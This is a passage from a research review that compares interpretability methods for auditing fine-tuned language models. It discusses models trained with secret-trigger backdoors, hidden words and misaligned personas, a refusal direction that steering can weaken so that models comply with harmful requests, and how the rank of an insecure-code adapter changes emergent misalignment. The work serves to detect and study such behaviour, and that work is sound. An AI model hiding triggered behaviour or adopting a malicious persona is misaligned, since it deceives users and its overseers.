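Even with better data, a sparse adapter could also imitate a fine-tune's outputs by a different method from the original. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders to imitate a tiny network that takes the absolute value of each input coordinate. The network uses two units per coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative. On ordinary data, the transcoder learned the same units. Olah then made 5 per cent of the data copies of a single point, with 1 in the first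 three coordinates and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature that activates on this point and writes all three outputs. Its answers were still right, and it needed only one active feature where the network uses three, but nothing in the network corresponds to that feature.

The template features could conceivably have arisen in the same way, because the formatting they respond to is repeated in every transcript, though it makes up a far smaller share of the text than Olah's repeated point did. The features affect the imitation either way, but it is unclear whether the original model has separate parts that do the same job.

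Two studies of ordinary transcoders show how large the problem can be. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a small language model whose MLPs use only eight neurons per token, so the correct decomposition was known. A transcoder reproduced one layer with an error of about 1 per cent, yet the closest match to each true write direction had an average cosine similarity of only 0.71. For an SAE, the average was 0.47. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that many features were near copies of single MLP neurons. These near copies made up most of the features that reappeared when a transcoder was retrained with a different random seed. The other features varied more between runs and contributed little to matching how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input.

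It isn't clear how these results apply to adapters. There is no reason to expect a feature that describes the difference between two MLPs to copy a neuron they share, so it might be one of the unstable kind or reflect a real change. Training a second adapter with a new seed would show which features recur. One could also check whether small changes in the input affect the adapter's output in the same way as they affect the difference between the two MLPs' outputs. Olah found that rewarding this kind of match removed the false feature.

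The adapter has to reproduce the fine-tuned model's residual stream at each layer, which leaves little room for it to reach the same answer by a different route. Hu and colleagues suggest that features spanning several layers might improve the method, but these could weaken that constraint. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model in which such features replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps, while still matching its behaviour.

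### What each reasoning adapter supports

The rank-1 adapter of Ward and colleagues is itself a fine-tune, so it supports the claim that one direction per matrix is enough to give Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct most of the benefit of training on 1,000 examples. It is only indirect evidence about full fine-tuning.

The transcoder adapter describes a model that was trained without any restriction, though it can't show how small a change would have been enough. It supports the claim that, in this 7-billion-parameter model, a small share of the MLP changes causes most of the hesitation, and that this hesitation adds much more to the length of answers than to their accuracy. The claim is approximate because the adapter imitates the fine-tuned model only approximately.

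The causal evidence is also better for the transcoder adapter. Steering along the rank-1 directions was inconclusive, and the effect of random noise on Llama makes it more likely that the "Wait" produced by steering had little to do with the directions themselves. Removing the transcoder adapter's hesitation features changed a behaviour the researchers had specified beforehand, while removing random features did not.

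In the rank-1 adapter, the MLP part produced most of the gain on MATH500, and in the 7-billion-parameter model the fine-tuned attention achieved little without the new MLPs. But much of the improvement from reasoning training can come from elsewhere when the MLPs can't change, so these two studies don't show that such training works mainly through the MLPs in general. Shao and Wu also trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples with its MLPs frozen, changing only the attention output matrices, the normalisation parameters and the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back. The model solved 11 of 30 problems on AIME'24, as many as after full fine-tuning and 6 more than before. On MATH500 it achieved about three quarters of the full gain, and on GPQA-Diamond about a third. Where the change appears in an adapter therefore depends partly on which weights the original training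 was allowed to change.

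## Comparing models after unconstrained fine-tuning

One way to describe a finished fine-tune is to rebuild part of it with a transcoder adapter. A more direct way is to run the same text through the base and fine-tuned models, record their activations, and look for systematic differences. This changes neither model, so it works even when someone else did the fine-tuning and kept the training data private.

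### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that covers two models at once. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024. For each token, it takes in both models' activations and computes a single list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on. Each feature has two decoder vectors, u for rebuilding the base model's activation and w for rebuilding the fine-tuned model's:

h_base ≈ f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + …

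h_tuned ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

If only the fine-tuned model uses a feature, its u vector has nothing to contribute, and training should shrink it towards zero. The relative lengths of the two vectors should therefore show which model a feature belongs to. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, express this as a score:

½ (1 + (‖w‖ − ‖u‖) / max(‖w‖, ‖u‖))

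The score is 0.5 if the vectors are equally long, 0.75 if w is twice as long as u, and 1 if u is zero. They trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and Google's chat version of it, and called features that scored above 0.9 "chat-only" and those that scored between 0.4 and 0.6 "shared".

### False chat-only features

Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder limits the number of active features with an L1 penalty, which adds f(‖u‖ + ‖w‖) to the loss for each feature. Minder and colleagues noticed that this penalty can make a feature look chat-only when the base model has it too.

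One way is for the penalty to shrink a useful vector to zero. Suppose a concept has size 1 in the chat model's activations and 0.4 in the base model's, its strength f is 1, and the penalty has a weight of 0.8. For each model, training minimises (size − ℓ)² + 0.8ℓ, where ℓ is the vector length, which gives ℓ = size − 0.4. The chat vector then has length 0.6 and the base vector has length 0, so the feature scores 1, as if the base model lacked the concept.

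The other way is for one concept to split into two features. If both models have a concept at size 1, a single shared feature has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that always activate together have the same total penalty, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature. In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

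Their test for false chat-only features, latent scaling, ignores u. It takes the chat vector w and finds the multiple β that best accounts for the base model's activations, by minimising the sum over many tokens of

‖βfw − h_base‖²

The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives a second β. The ratio of the first to the second is near 0 for a feature that really is specific to the chat model and near 1 for one that both models have equally. In the shrinkage example the ratio is 0.4, which shows that the feature is not specific to the chat model. To distinguish the two causes, Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its reconstruction error. A shrunken feature shows up in the error for the base model's activations, and a split one shows up in the part of the reconstruction that comes from other features.

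Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed the test. The researchers then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, the rule in Ward and colleagues' SAE that keeps only the strongest features across a batch. BatchTopK limits the number of active features instead of penalizing their total length, so it doesn't directly push useful vectors to shrink, and splitting a concept takes up two of the limited active features instead of one. Most chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. The L1 crosscoder had separated its features clearly into base-only, shared and chat-only groups, so a clear separation did not guarantee that the chat-only features were real.

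### What the crosscoder captures of chat training

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features account for how the two models behave. They used the crosscoder's features to change the base model's middle-layer activations, ran the result through the later layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions still were from the chat model's. The full set of features closed 59 per cent of the gap over whole answers and 78 per cent over the first few words. When they split the 3,176 highest-scoring BatchTopK features in half by score, the top half closed 50 per cent of the gap over the first few words and the bottom half only 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half.

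But the crosscoder's reconstruction error on the chat model's activations closed slightly more of the gap over whole answers than the features did. So for long answers, the dictionary misses at least as much of what matters as it captures.

The BatchTopK chat-only features are easy to describe. Individual features respond to requests for harmful instructions, stereotypes, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own feelings. About 40 per cent of the chat-only features activate mostly on the chat template, the fixed formatting that separates the user's words from the model's. Giving the base model the chat model's activations on that formatting alone worked at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the features. Hu, Ward and colleagues found that features on the same kind of formatting helped their reasoning model hesitate, so two methods applied to different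 fine-tunes both suggest that the template matters.

A crosscoder can't show whether chat training created a concept or taught the model to use an existing one in new contexts. Minder and colleagues call this a significant limitation. It matters here because much other evidence suggests that fine-tuning mostly reuses what a model already has.

### SAEs trained on the difference

Crosscoders also tend to learn features the two models share, since one shared feature reduces the error for both. An alternative is to subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and train an ordinary SAE on the difference. Whatever fine-tuning left unchanged cancels out, so the whole dictionary can represent the changes. However, the resulting features show only that activations moved in some direction, not whether that direction was already active in the base model.

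Prasanth K trained 24 of these SAEs on Gemma-2-9B, one for each combination of four adapter ranks and six layers. The adapters were trained on 10,000 general instructions. The paper treats the difference as the adapter's own output, BAx, but at a late layer the difference also includes the frozen model's response to every change made at earlier layers.

For each of the 16,384 features in each SAE, K looked for the closest match in Gemma Scope, Google's public set of SAEs for the base model. The closest matches had an average cosine similarity of only 0.071, and at most 0.02 per cent of the features had a match above 0.7. K concludes that adapters work largely in directions that tools built for the base model can't detect, which would leave a gap in safety audits.

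The paper gives an expected value of roughly 0 for random directions, which is right for a single random pair, but K took the best of 16,384 matches. In this model's 3,584 dimensions, a random pair typically has a similarity of about ±0.017, and the best of 16,384 would be about 0.066. The medians K reports are between 0.065 and 0.067. A second measure compares the 256 main directions of each dictionary and gives an average angle of 74 degrees, while random sets of that size would give about 77. A typical feature of the difference is therefore no closer to Gemma Scope than a random direction is.

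This could mean that the adapters do something new, or that the SAEs are poor. K trained each SAE on about a million tokens, so many features may have barely moved from their random starting directions. To interpret the mismatch, we would need to know how well two SAEs match when both describe the base model, and K acknowledges that the study lacks this baseline. The nearest comparison is by Ghosh and colleagues, who found 29 per cent close matches between SAEs trained on different amounts of data. K found far fewer, but used a fiftieth of the smaller amount of data in that comparison. The study therefore doesn't establish that the mismatch is larger than the normal variation between SAEs. Training another SAE on the base model's activations, with the same recipe and the same million tokens, would show whether it is. If that SAE also scored around 0.07, K's result would not be evidence about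 LoRA.

K also reports that Gemma Scope's SAEs reconstructed the differences with errors larger than the differences themselves. These errors are less serious than they seem because Google trained the SAEs on whole activations rather than on differences. The adapters also left the model's answers to K's test prompts unchanged, so there was no new behaviour to link features to.

### Reading the average difference

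The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) compares two models' activations without a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning data. They subtracted one model's middle-layer activations from the other's and averaged the differences across passages, separately for each of the first five tokens, which gives five vectors.

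They read each vector with Patchscope, which inserts it into the model during a prompt that repeats words ("man → man", "hello → hello"), so that the model predicts a word for what the vector represents. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top predictions included "Culinary". They also use the vector to steer the fine-tuned model while it answers an unrelated request, at the highest strength that still gives coherent text. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

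The test set had 33 fine-tuned models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six were emergently misaligned, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one was the cat lover. To measure how useful the vectors were, the researchers gave the results to an auditing agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model's fine-tuning was for. Another language model graded each answer from 1 to 5. A 2 meant roughly that the agent had found the general topic, and a 4 required specific details.

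| Agent | Prompts it could send to the models | Scored at least 2 | Scored at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without ADL | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with ADL did better with no questions than the agent without it did with 50. The thirtyfold gain on details claimed in the abstract depends on the 1 per cent in the bottom row. A weaker agent, run only once, scored 60 per cent with ADL and 6 per cent without it, a tenfold gain.

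### Why narrow fine-tunes are so easy to read

Minder, Slocum and colleagues present this success largely as a warning, because they think these models have overfitted. If every training document is about cake, a model can reduce its error by representing cake all the time, even at the start of an unrelated web page. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activations that lay along the average difference with the base model's value. Three small models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, and two of them became better at predicting ordinary web text.

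This fits what Wang, Engels and colleagues saw in single-layer adapters, which often added nearly the same vector to every token. The results also suggest that the learned behaviour can persist as the trace weakens. Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the trace considerably, even at one unrelated sample for every ten. In one Llama model, that amount removed the trace but also weakened the model's belief in the false facts. Emergently misaligned models, by contrast, stayed misaligned when ordinary chat data was mixed into their training, although their traces became fainter.

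Broader fine-tuning left much weaker traces. The researchers saw little or no trace of ordinary chat training in three models. Three vision-language models trained on biomedical, food or satellite images had faint traces, which still helped the agent in some cases. Most of the models that interpretability researchers build for testing are narrowly fine-tuned, including the misaligned ones with rank-1 adapters, so a method that works well on them may do much worse on a model used in a real product.

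### A crosscoder for small changes

Ordinary crosscoders struggle with narrow fine-tunes because the change is too small to add much to the reconstruction error, so features that both models share take up nearly all of the dictionary. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss for predicting the difference between the two models' activations. It also reserves 80 per cent of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models, and only these features can contribute to that prediction. Part of the training text consists of answers that the two models generated to the same general prompts, which makes the differences more visible.

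They tested it on ten narrow fine-tunes, six of them emergently misaligned. For each model, they took the three features with the most extreme relative lengths and checked what activated them and what steering with them did. In all ten models, at least one of the three features passed. An earlier design with reserved features succeeded on six models, and two ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on at most five.

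The misaligned models usually had two important features. One made answers more harmful, even in the base model, so fine-tuning seems to have activated something already there. The other controlled refusal. Strengthening it made the model refuse harmless requests, and weakening it made the model comply with harmful ones. A rank-1 adapter would have had to represent both effects along a single direction. The cat-lover model was harder to interpret because steering had weak effects on unrelated prompts and, in the base model, produced affection for animals in general.

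Kassem and colleagues included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text by default, which an outside auditor often couldn't do, though they report similar results without it. They also compared the features with ADL by having GPT-5.2 guess each model's purpose from five examples and two steered answers. The scores were similar except on the cat-lover model, where ADL did better. They took ADL's scores from the best published results rather than rerunning it, so the comparison is rough.

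The claim that the method has no false positives is weaker. Kassem and colleagues define a false positive as a method finding no useful feature in a model, which most people would call a miss. They also write that, in most cases, only the top feature of the three had a systematic effect, so the other two were false positives by the usual definition.

They ran one proper check, comparing a model with an exact copy of itself. Every feature that was free to differ had almost equal vectors, with relative lengths between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal. This is reassuring, but the test is easy because identical models have identical activations on the same text, which leaves no difference for the extra loss to fit. A harder test would use a model fine-tuned briefly on ordinary text. That changes many activations slightly but teaches the model nothing in particular, so any convincing story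 from the comparison would be a false positive.

### Training a model to describe its own change

Another option is to ask the fine-tuned model what changed. Models are bad at answering this, so Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) train them to do it in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, starts with thousands of fine-tuned versions of one base model, each with a known description of what changed. They train a single rank-16 adapter to make any of these versions give the right description when the adapter is added to it. They then add the adapter to a version not used in training and ask the same question.

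In the main experiment, each version had a rank-1 adapter that made it bring up a topic, such as basketball, only if the prompt began with a secret code. Goel and colleagues trained on 4,660 versions and tested on 100 others with new topics. In a second experiment, the versions had learned to write stories about a news event, and the task was to recover a headline they had never seen. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

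| Method | Hidden topic, Qwen3-4B | Headline, Qwen3-4B | Hidden topic, Gemma3-4B | Headline, Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 | 1.16 | 4.56 |
| Asking without an adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

The adapters are very accurate on the kind of change they trained on but almost useless on the other kind. They worked without the secret code, and they still worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead. But when Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to name the code, it got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models. The researchers suggest that working backwards from a response to its trigger may be a harder problem.

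The adapter trained only on rank-1 changes also worked on higher-rank LoRA changes. On full fine-tunes it did well with Gemma3-4B and noticeably worse with Qwen3-4B, though still better than chance. So rank-1 and full fine-tunes trained for the same behaviour share something, though not necessarily the mechanism. Both kinds of model are primed to produce text about a particular topic, and the adapter may only need to elicit it. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter responds to the changed weights or to the activations they produce.

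### How these methods compare with constrained adapters

| Method | What it requires | Main cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained adapter | Control over the fine-tuning | Little beyond the fine-tuning itself | The whole change |
| Crosscoder or difference SAE | Both models | A new dictionary for each pair (about 200 million tokens for Delta-Crosscoder) | One layer, with some error |
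| Activation Difference Lens | Both models | Short runs on 10,000 passages, and a language model to interpret the results | The average change at one layer |
| Diff Interpretation Tuning | The fine-tuned model, and an adapter made for its base model | Thousands of practice fine-tunes for each base model | The answer to one question |

The largest practical difference is whether the method requires control over training. Someone who downloads a suspicious model can't retrain it with a sparse adapter, but ADL could produce a first guess about what the fine-tune did with fairly little compute. For a developer who controls the training, the adapter's advantage is that its latents account for everything the fine-tune did. Crosscoders can't guarantee this, and the one for Gemma's chat training missed a large part of what mattered.

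Constrained adapters also allow better causal tests. Most of the evidence for the other methods comes from steering, which shows that a direction can produce a behaviour but not that the fine-tuned model relies on it. This matters for emergent misalignment, where two nearly perpendicular directions each produced harmful answers. Kassem and colleagues found that steering made the base model misaligned more easily than it made a misaligned model safe. Masiak and colleagues used TopKLoRA to switch off a set of latents, which stopped a backdoor almost completely. However, their search needed both the trigger and the response, whereas Diff Interpretation Tuning can find a hidden topic with neither.

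A crosscoder can produce a false positive by attributing to fine-tuning a feature the base model already had. An adapter latent can't produce this error because it didn't exist before fine-tuning, but its label may be misleading, or it may be one of many equivalent ways to represent the same change.

None of these studies directly compares the two approaches by interpreting both a constrained adapter and an unrestricted fine-tune of the same model on the same data. The methods meant for unrestricted models have also mostly had an easier test, since most of ADL's 33 models were LoRA fine-tunes. Minder, Slocum and colleagues retrained three small models on three sets of false facts with full fine-tuning. The traces were clear in both the LoRA and full fine-tuning versions, and slightly stronger in the latter. This is the closest anyone has come to a direct comparison, and it suggests that low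 rank doesn't cause the constant bias. But they analyzed both versions using the same averages and did not examine the adapters' latents.

The misaligned Qwen2.5-14B with one rank-1 adapter would be a good first test for model-comparison tools. On any text, its activations just after layer 24 differ from the base model's by exactly sb, where s is the scaled latent and b is the write direction, so the right answer is known in advance. ADL's average should lie along b, and a difference SAE should need only two features, one for each sign of s. Any other feature would be an artefact. Researchers could then use the same tools, with a known error rate, on a model fully fine-tuned on the same bad advice.

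## How adapter rank changes what insecure-code training teaches

LoRA and full fine-tuning left much the same trace when Minder, Slocum and colleagues trained models on false facts, but this may not hold for insecure code. The training set that first produced emergent misalignment pairs 6,000 coding requests with answers that contain undisclosed security flaws. A model could fit this data by learning to write flawed code, or by becoming more like a character who would write it on purpose. Two studies suggest that an adapter's rank affects which of these happens, but their results differ on which ranks cause the most misalignment.

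*Open problems in emergent misalignment* is a list of follow-up experiments that the effect's discoverers published in 2025, soon after finding it. They had trained all their open-weight models with LoRA, and the list asks what full fine-tuning or a different rank would do.

### A shortcut through an existing trait

In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025), the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI suggests, based on an idea from its paper reading group, that a low-rank adapter may have too few directions to build a new mechanism that writes insecure code and does nothing else. Training can then reduce the error more easily by amplifying the model's existing representation of malicious characters, which also brings out those characters' other traits. A higher-rank adapter, or full fine-tuning, would have room for the specific skill.

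A reader had posted much the same idea under the list of open problems, predicting that higher-rank adapters would learn the narrow lesson and hoping to find the strongest misalignment at the lowest possible rank. FAR.AI expected misalignment to peak at intermediate ranks, reasoning that a very low-rank adapter can't learn anything new. The reader's prediction follows more naturally from the hypothesis, because amplifying an existing trait requires learning little. Turner and colleagues have since misaligned a model with one rank-1 adapter on one matrix.

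There is good evidence that such a trait exists. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text, then looked for features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. One, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it misaligned the original GPT-4o, and weakening it made the misaligned versions safer. They also misaligned a reasoning model with reinforcement learning, which seems unlikely to have built a malicious character from nothing because it supplies only a score for each answer.

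In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did. These findings show that the models already contain features a small adapter could amplify, but not that the adapter's rank matters.

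### FAR.AI's sweep from rank 2 to rank 512

FAR.AI trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the model in which Betley and colleagues had replicated their result, with adapters of 18 different ranks and three random seeds per rank. Error on unseen insecure code fell steadily as rank rose, so larger adapters learned the task better. Average misalignment was low at small ranks, peaked near rank 50 and then declined.

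FAR.AI had predicted this pattern, but the evidence for it is weak. Only about 2 per cent of answers were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two of the eight questions, one asking for the model's wish and the other for a way to make a quick buck. Some of the other questions showed different patterns. Misalignment also remained statistically significant at the highest ranks, where it should have nearly disappeared under the hypothesis.

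The decline after the peak has other possible causes. Above rank 192, FAR.AI had to compress the model to 4 bits per weight to fit it in memory. Models that had learned the task better were also more likely to answer ordinary questions with code, which the judge tended to mark as incoherent, and incoherent answers can't count as misaligned. This alone could make the rate of misaligned answers fall as rank increases. Memory limits also ruled out full fine-tuning, the most direct test of the hypothesis.

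### LoRA and full fine-tuning on identical data

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, ran that test on both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B. They trained each version for one pass over the 6,000 examples, using either rank-32 LoRA or full fine-tuning, with the same prompt format. For comparison, they trained matching models on secure answers to the same requests. The table shows the percentage of answers to the usual eight questions that were misaligned.

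| Starting model | Method | Misaligned after insecure code | Excess over secure code, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | LoRA | 3.41% | 3.31 (0.84 to 6.28) |
| Instruction-tuned | Full fine-tuning | 0.34% | 0.16 (−0.06 to 0.47) |
| Pretrained only | LoRA | 1.84% | 1.41 (0.47 to 2.78) |
| Pretrained only | Full fine-tuning | 0.06% | −0.03 (−0.28 to 0.16) |

The difference between 3.4 and 0.3 per cent is the strongest evidence that the restriction can create the behaviour under study, and it holds up reasonably well. The rate under full fine-tuning stayed near zero with all four random seeds. It was also near zero at every checkpoint of one run, including an early one when the model still wrote mostly prose, so there was no sign of a misaligned phase that later training hid.

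Drake and Eberstadt used a learning rate of 0.00001 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. They therefore repeated full fine-tuning at three learning rates, including LoRA's, and for one to three passes through the data. In each of these runs, at most 1.6 per cent of coherent prose answers were misaligned. This figure excludes answers in code, which matters because the fully fine-tuned models often replied in code. They do not report the same range of settings for LoRA, even though LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning and had a lower one here.

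They also trained adapters of four ranks on the instruction-tuned model, with one seed each.

| Rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

With 800 answers per model, the rates in the second column correspond to 83, 59, 41 and 10 misaligned answers. Chance variation in the answers can't explain a drop from 83 to 10. Part of the drop occurs because the rank-64 model answered in coherent prose less often than the others, but misalignment still falls fivefold when only answers in coherent prose are counted.

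Variation between training runs is harder to rule out. The same method at rank 32 gave 5.1 per cent here and 3.4 per cent in the main comparison. One LoRA run for another experiment produced one misaligned answer among 251 in coherent prose, a lower rate than the rank-64 model's. A single unlucky seed could explain the low figure at rank 64, though it would be a coincidence if chance put the results of all four runs in exactly the predicted order.

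The last column also supports the hypothesis only modestly. The rank-64 model wrote the most insecure code, but the rank-32 model wrote no more than the rank-1 model. The steadily falling error in FAR.AI's results is better evidence that higher-rank adapters learn the task more fully.

### Movement along the persona direction

Behaviour alone can't show whether low-rank training amplified an existing trait, so Drake and Eberstadt also measured how the activations had moved. They ran each model on a fixed set of texts before and after fine-tuning and took the average difference in late layers, which they call the drift, Δ. They then compared it with a persona direction P, computed from misaligned and aligned answers much as Soligo and colleagues had done:

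cos(Δ, P) = Δ · P / (‖Δ‖ ‖P‖)

The cosine between the drift and P is positive when fine-tuning moved the model towards the persona and negative when it moved the model away. For example, if P is (1, 0), a drift of (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6 and a drift of (−3, 4) has a cosine of −0.6.

The cosine was +0.17 at rank 1, +0.11 at rank 32, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt conclude from the change of sign that full fine-tuning isn't simply LoRA with a very high rank. As a check, they reduced the full update to its strongest directions, and the strongest one alone still had a cosine of about −0.12.

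These cosines are much larger in size than those of random directions, but their squares show that only about 3 per cent of the drift's squared length lies along the persona direction at rank 1, and 1 per cent for full fine-tuning. Much more of the drift runs from the instruction-tuned model back towards the pretrained one. Its cosine with the direction from the pretrained model to the instruction-tuned one was between −0.75 and −0.80 for both methods and for both secure and insecure code, which corresponds to more than half of the squared length. Because this also happened with secure code, losing some of its earlier instruction tuning was not enough to misalign the model.

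Drake and Eberstadt also measured how strongly the weight change itself writes along the persona direction, compared with a random change of the same size. For the instruction-tuned model, the table gives cosines from single runs and weight figures from four seeds.

| Training | Cosine, insecure code | Cosine, secure code | Weight concentration, insecure code | Weight concentration, secure code |
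|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | 0.00 | 3.7 times chance | 1.7 times chance |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | −0.05 | 1.4 times chance | 1.5 times chance |

LoRA's movement towards the persona is specific to insecure code, but full fine-tuning on either insecure or secure code apparently shifts this model slightly away from it. Averaged over four seeds, the cosine for full fine-tuning was −0.073 for insecure code and −0.065 for secure code, a difference well within the variation between runs. The shift may occur because the model becomes more inclined to answer in code. The negative sign is therefore not evidence that full fine-tuning teaches insecure code in a special way that avoids the persona.

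The choice of direction also favours LoRA. Drake and Eberstadt computed P from the answers of misaligned LoRA models because the fully fine-tuned ones gave too few misaligned answers. A LoRA model's drift may match P partly because P came from that model or one like it. If full fine-tuning produced the same trait along a different direction, this measurement would not detect it, although the fully fine-tuned model's good behaviour gives no reason to think this happened.

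There is also no single persona direction that all harmful training shares. Drake and Eberstadt compared directions from insecure code and from bad medical, financial and sports advice, after rescaling the activations so that directions in which all text varies a lot would not dominate. Code and medical advice overlapped most, with a cosine of 0.27, while the other pairs were between 0.03 and 0.12. By comparison, directions from different LoRA runs on insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. The malicious characters that different datasets bring out seem to be related but mostly distinct, which fits the near-zero overlap that Li and colleagues found between code and medical advice in Olmo.

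### Whether the adapters were short of capacity

The evidence suggests that a low-rank adapter amplifies the persona because doing so is easier, rather than because it has no room for anything else. Ward and colleagues' rank-1 adapter captured most of the benefit of training the same instruction-tuned model on reasoning problems, and writing a security flaw when someone asks for code doesn't seem harder to encode than that.

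Drake and Eberstadt tested this more directly. They trained a rank-32 adapter on insecure code, removing the persona direction from the model's late-layer activations at every training step but not during evaluation. Misalignment was 1.6 per cent, compared with 4.75 per cent after normal training and 4.4 per cent when they removed a random direction instead. The model still wrote insecure code in 8.0 per cent of its coherent code answers, compared with 10.4 per cent when they removed the random direction. The adapter therefore had enough capacity to learn much of the task without the persona direction. They ran each condition only once, but the results suggest that capacity affects which solution is easiest to find rather than which solutions are possible.

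Drake and Eberstadt reach a similar view by measuring how the training error changes as the activations move towards the persona. At the start of training, the slope was −0.52 for insecure code, so amplifying the persona reduced the error. After full fine-tuning, the slope was almost zero, as one would expect if the model had learned the task some other way. But a negative initial slope can't fully explain why LoRA training amplifies the persona, because the initial slope for secure code was −0.37, about 70 per cent as steep, and LoRA training on secure code did not amplify it.

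The timing of misalignment is a bigger problem for this explanation, because if the persona were an easy way to learn the task, it should appear while the model is still learning. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned twelve open-weight models on insecure code with rank-32 LoRA and tested them at intervals during training. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both random seeds. In the runs that produced misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the task by the last checkpoint before the misalignment became detectable.

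Misalignment may have begun earlier at a level too low to detect, so this doesn't refute the shortcut explanation. But it suggests another explanation, in which the model learns the task first and continued training then spreads the change to other behaviour. The learning rate also mattered: when Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o at 3 per cent of the default rate, misalignment fell by about three quarters while the model kept almost all of its task performance.

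Their explanation doesn't easily account for the contrast in Qwen2.5-32B, though. Full fine-tuning moved the activations about 1.75 times as far as rank-1 LoRA did, yet caused far less misalignment, and training for up to three passes didn't make it emerge. Checking the rank-1 model at intervals during training would help separate the two explanations, because the persona should appear early if it is a shortcut and late if it results from overtraining.

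### Where capacity does not prevent misalignment

Full fine-tuning doesn't generally prevent misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the same two models on bad medical advice, about 22 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1 per cent after good medical advice. The rate was 13.9 per cent after risky financial advice and 6.4 per cent after dangerous sports advice. All three kinds of advice are openly harmful, whereas insecure code looks like an ordinary answer to anyone who doesn't notice the flaw. But the rate doesn't depend only on how open the harm is. In a separate rating of the training answers, the sports advice was rated the most explicitly harmful of the three and the medical advice the least.

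Drake and Eberstadt propose that misalignment depends on both capacity and the "distance" between the task and the persona. Medical advice is close to the persona, so learning it misaligns the model whatever the method. Insecure code is further away, so a model with enough capacity can learn it separately from the persona. This explanation fits the results, but they admit that their direct measure of distance barely distinguishes medical advice from code.

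As a substitute, they use the slope of the training error along the persona direction after full fine-tuning. The slope puts the four datasets in the same order as their misalignment rates, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 24. However, the slope can't be measured until the model is trained, and by then its misalignment can be tested. A misaligned model probably relies on the persona to fit its training data, so the slope may be a consequence of misalignment rather than a way to predict it.

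GPT-4o is the hardest case for the capacity explanation. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues misaligned it with insecure code, using what Drake and Eberstadt describe as full fine-tuning, the method that left Qwen2.5-32B aligned. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code may be closer to the persona in GPT-4o, but nobody outside OpenAI can measure this, and without an independent measure one could explain any exception by assuming a different distance. The GPT-4o results from the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment are a weaker counterexample, because they used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, which *Open problems in emergent misalignment* says certainly trains only a small part of the model.

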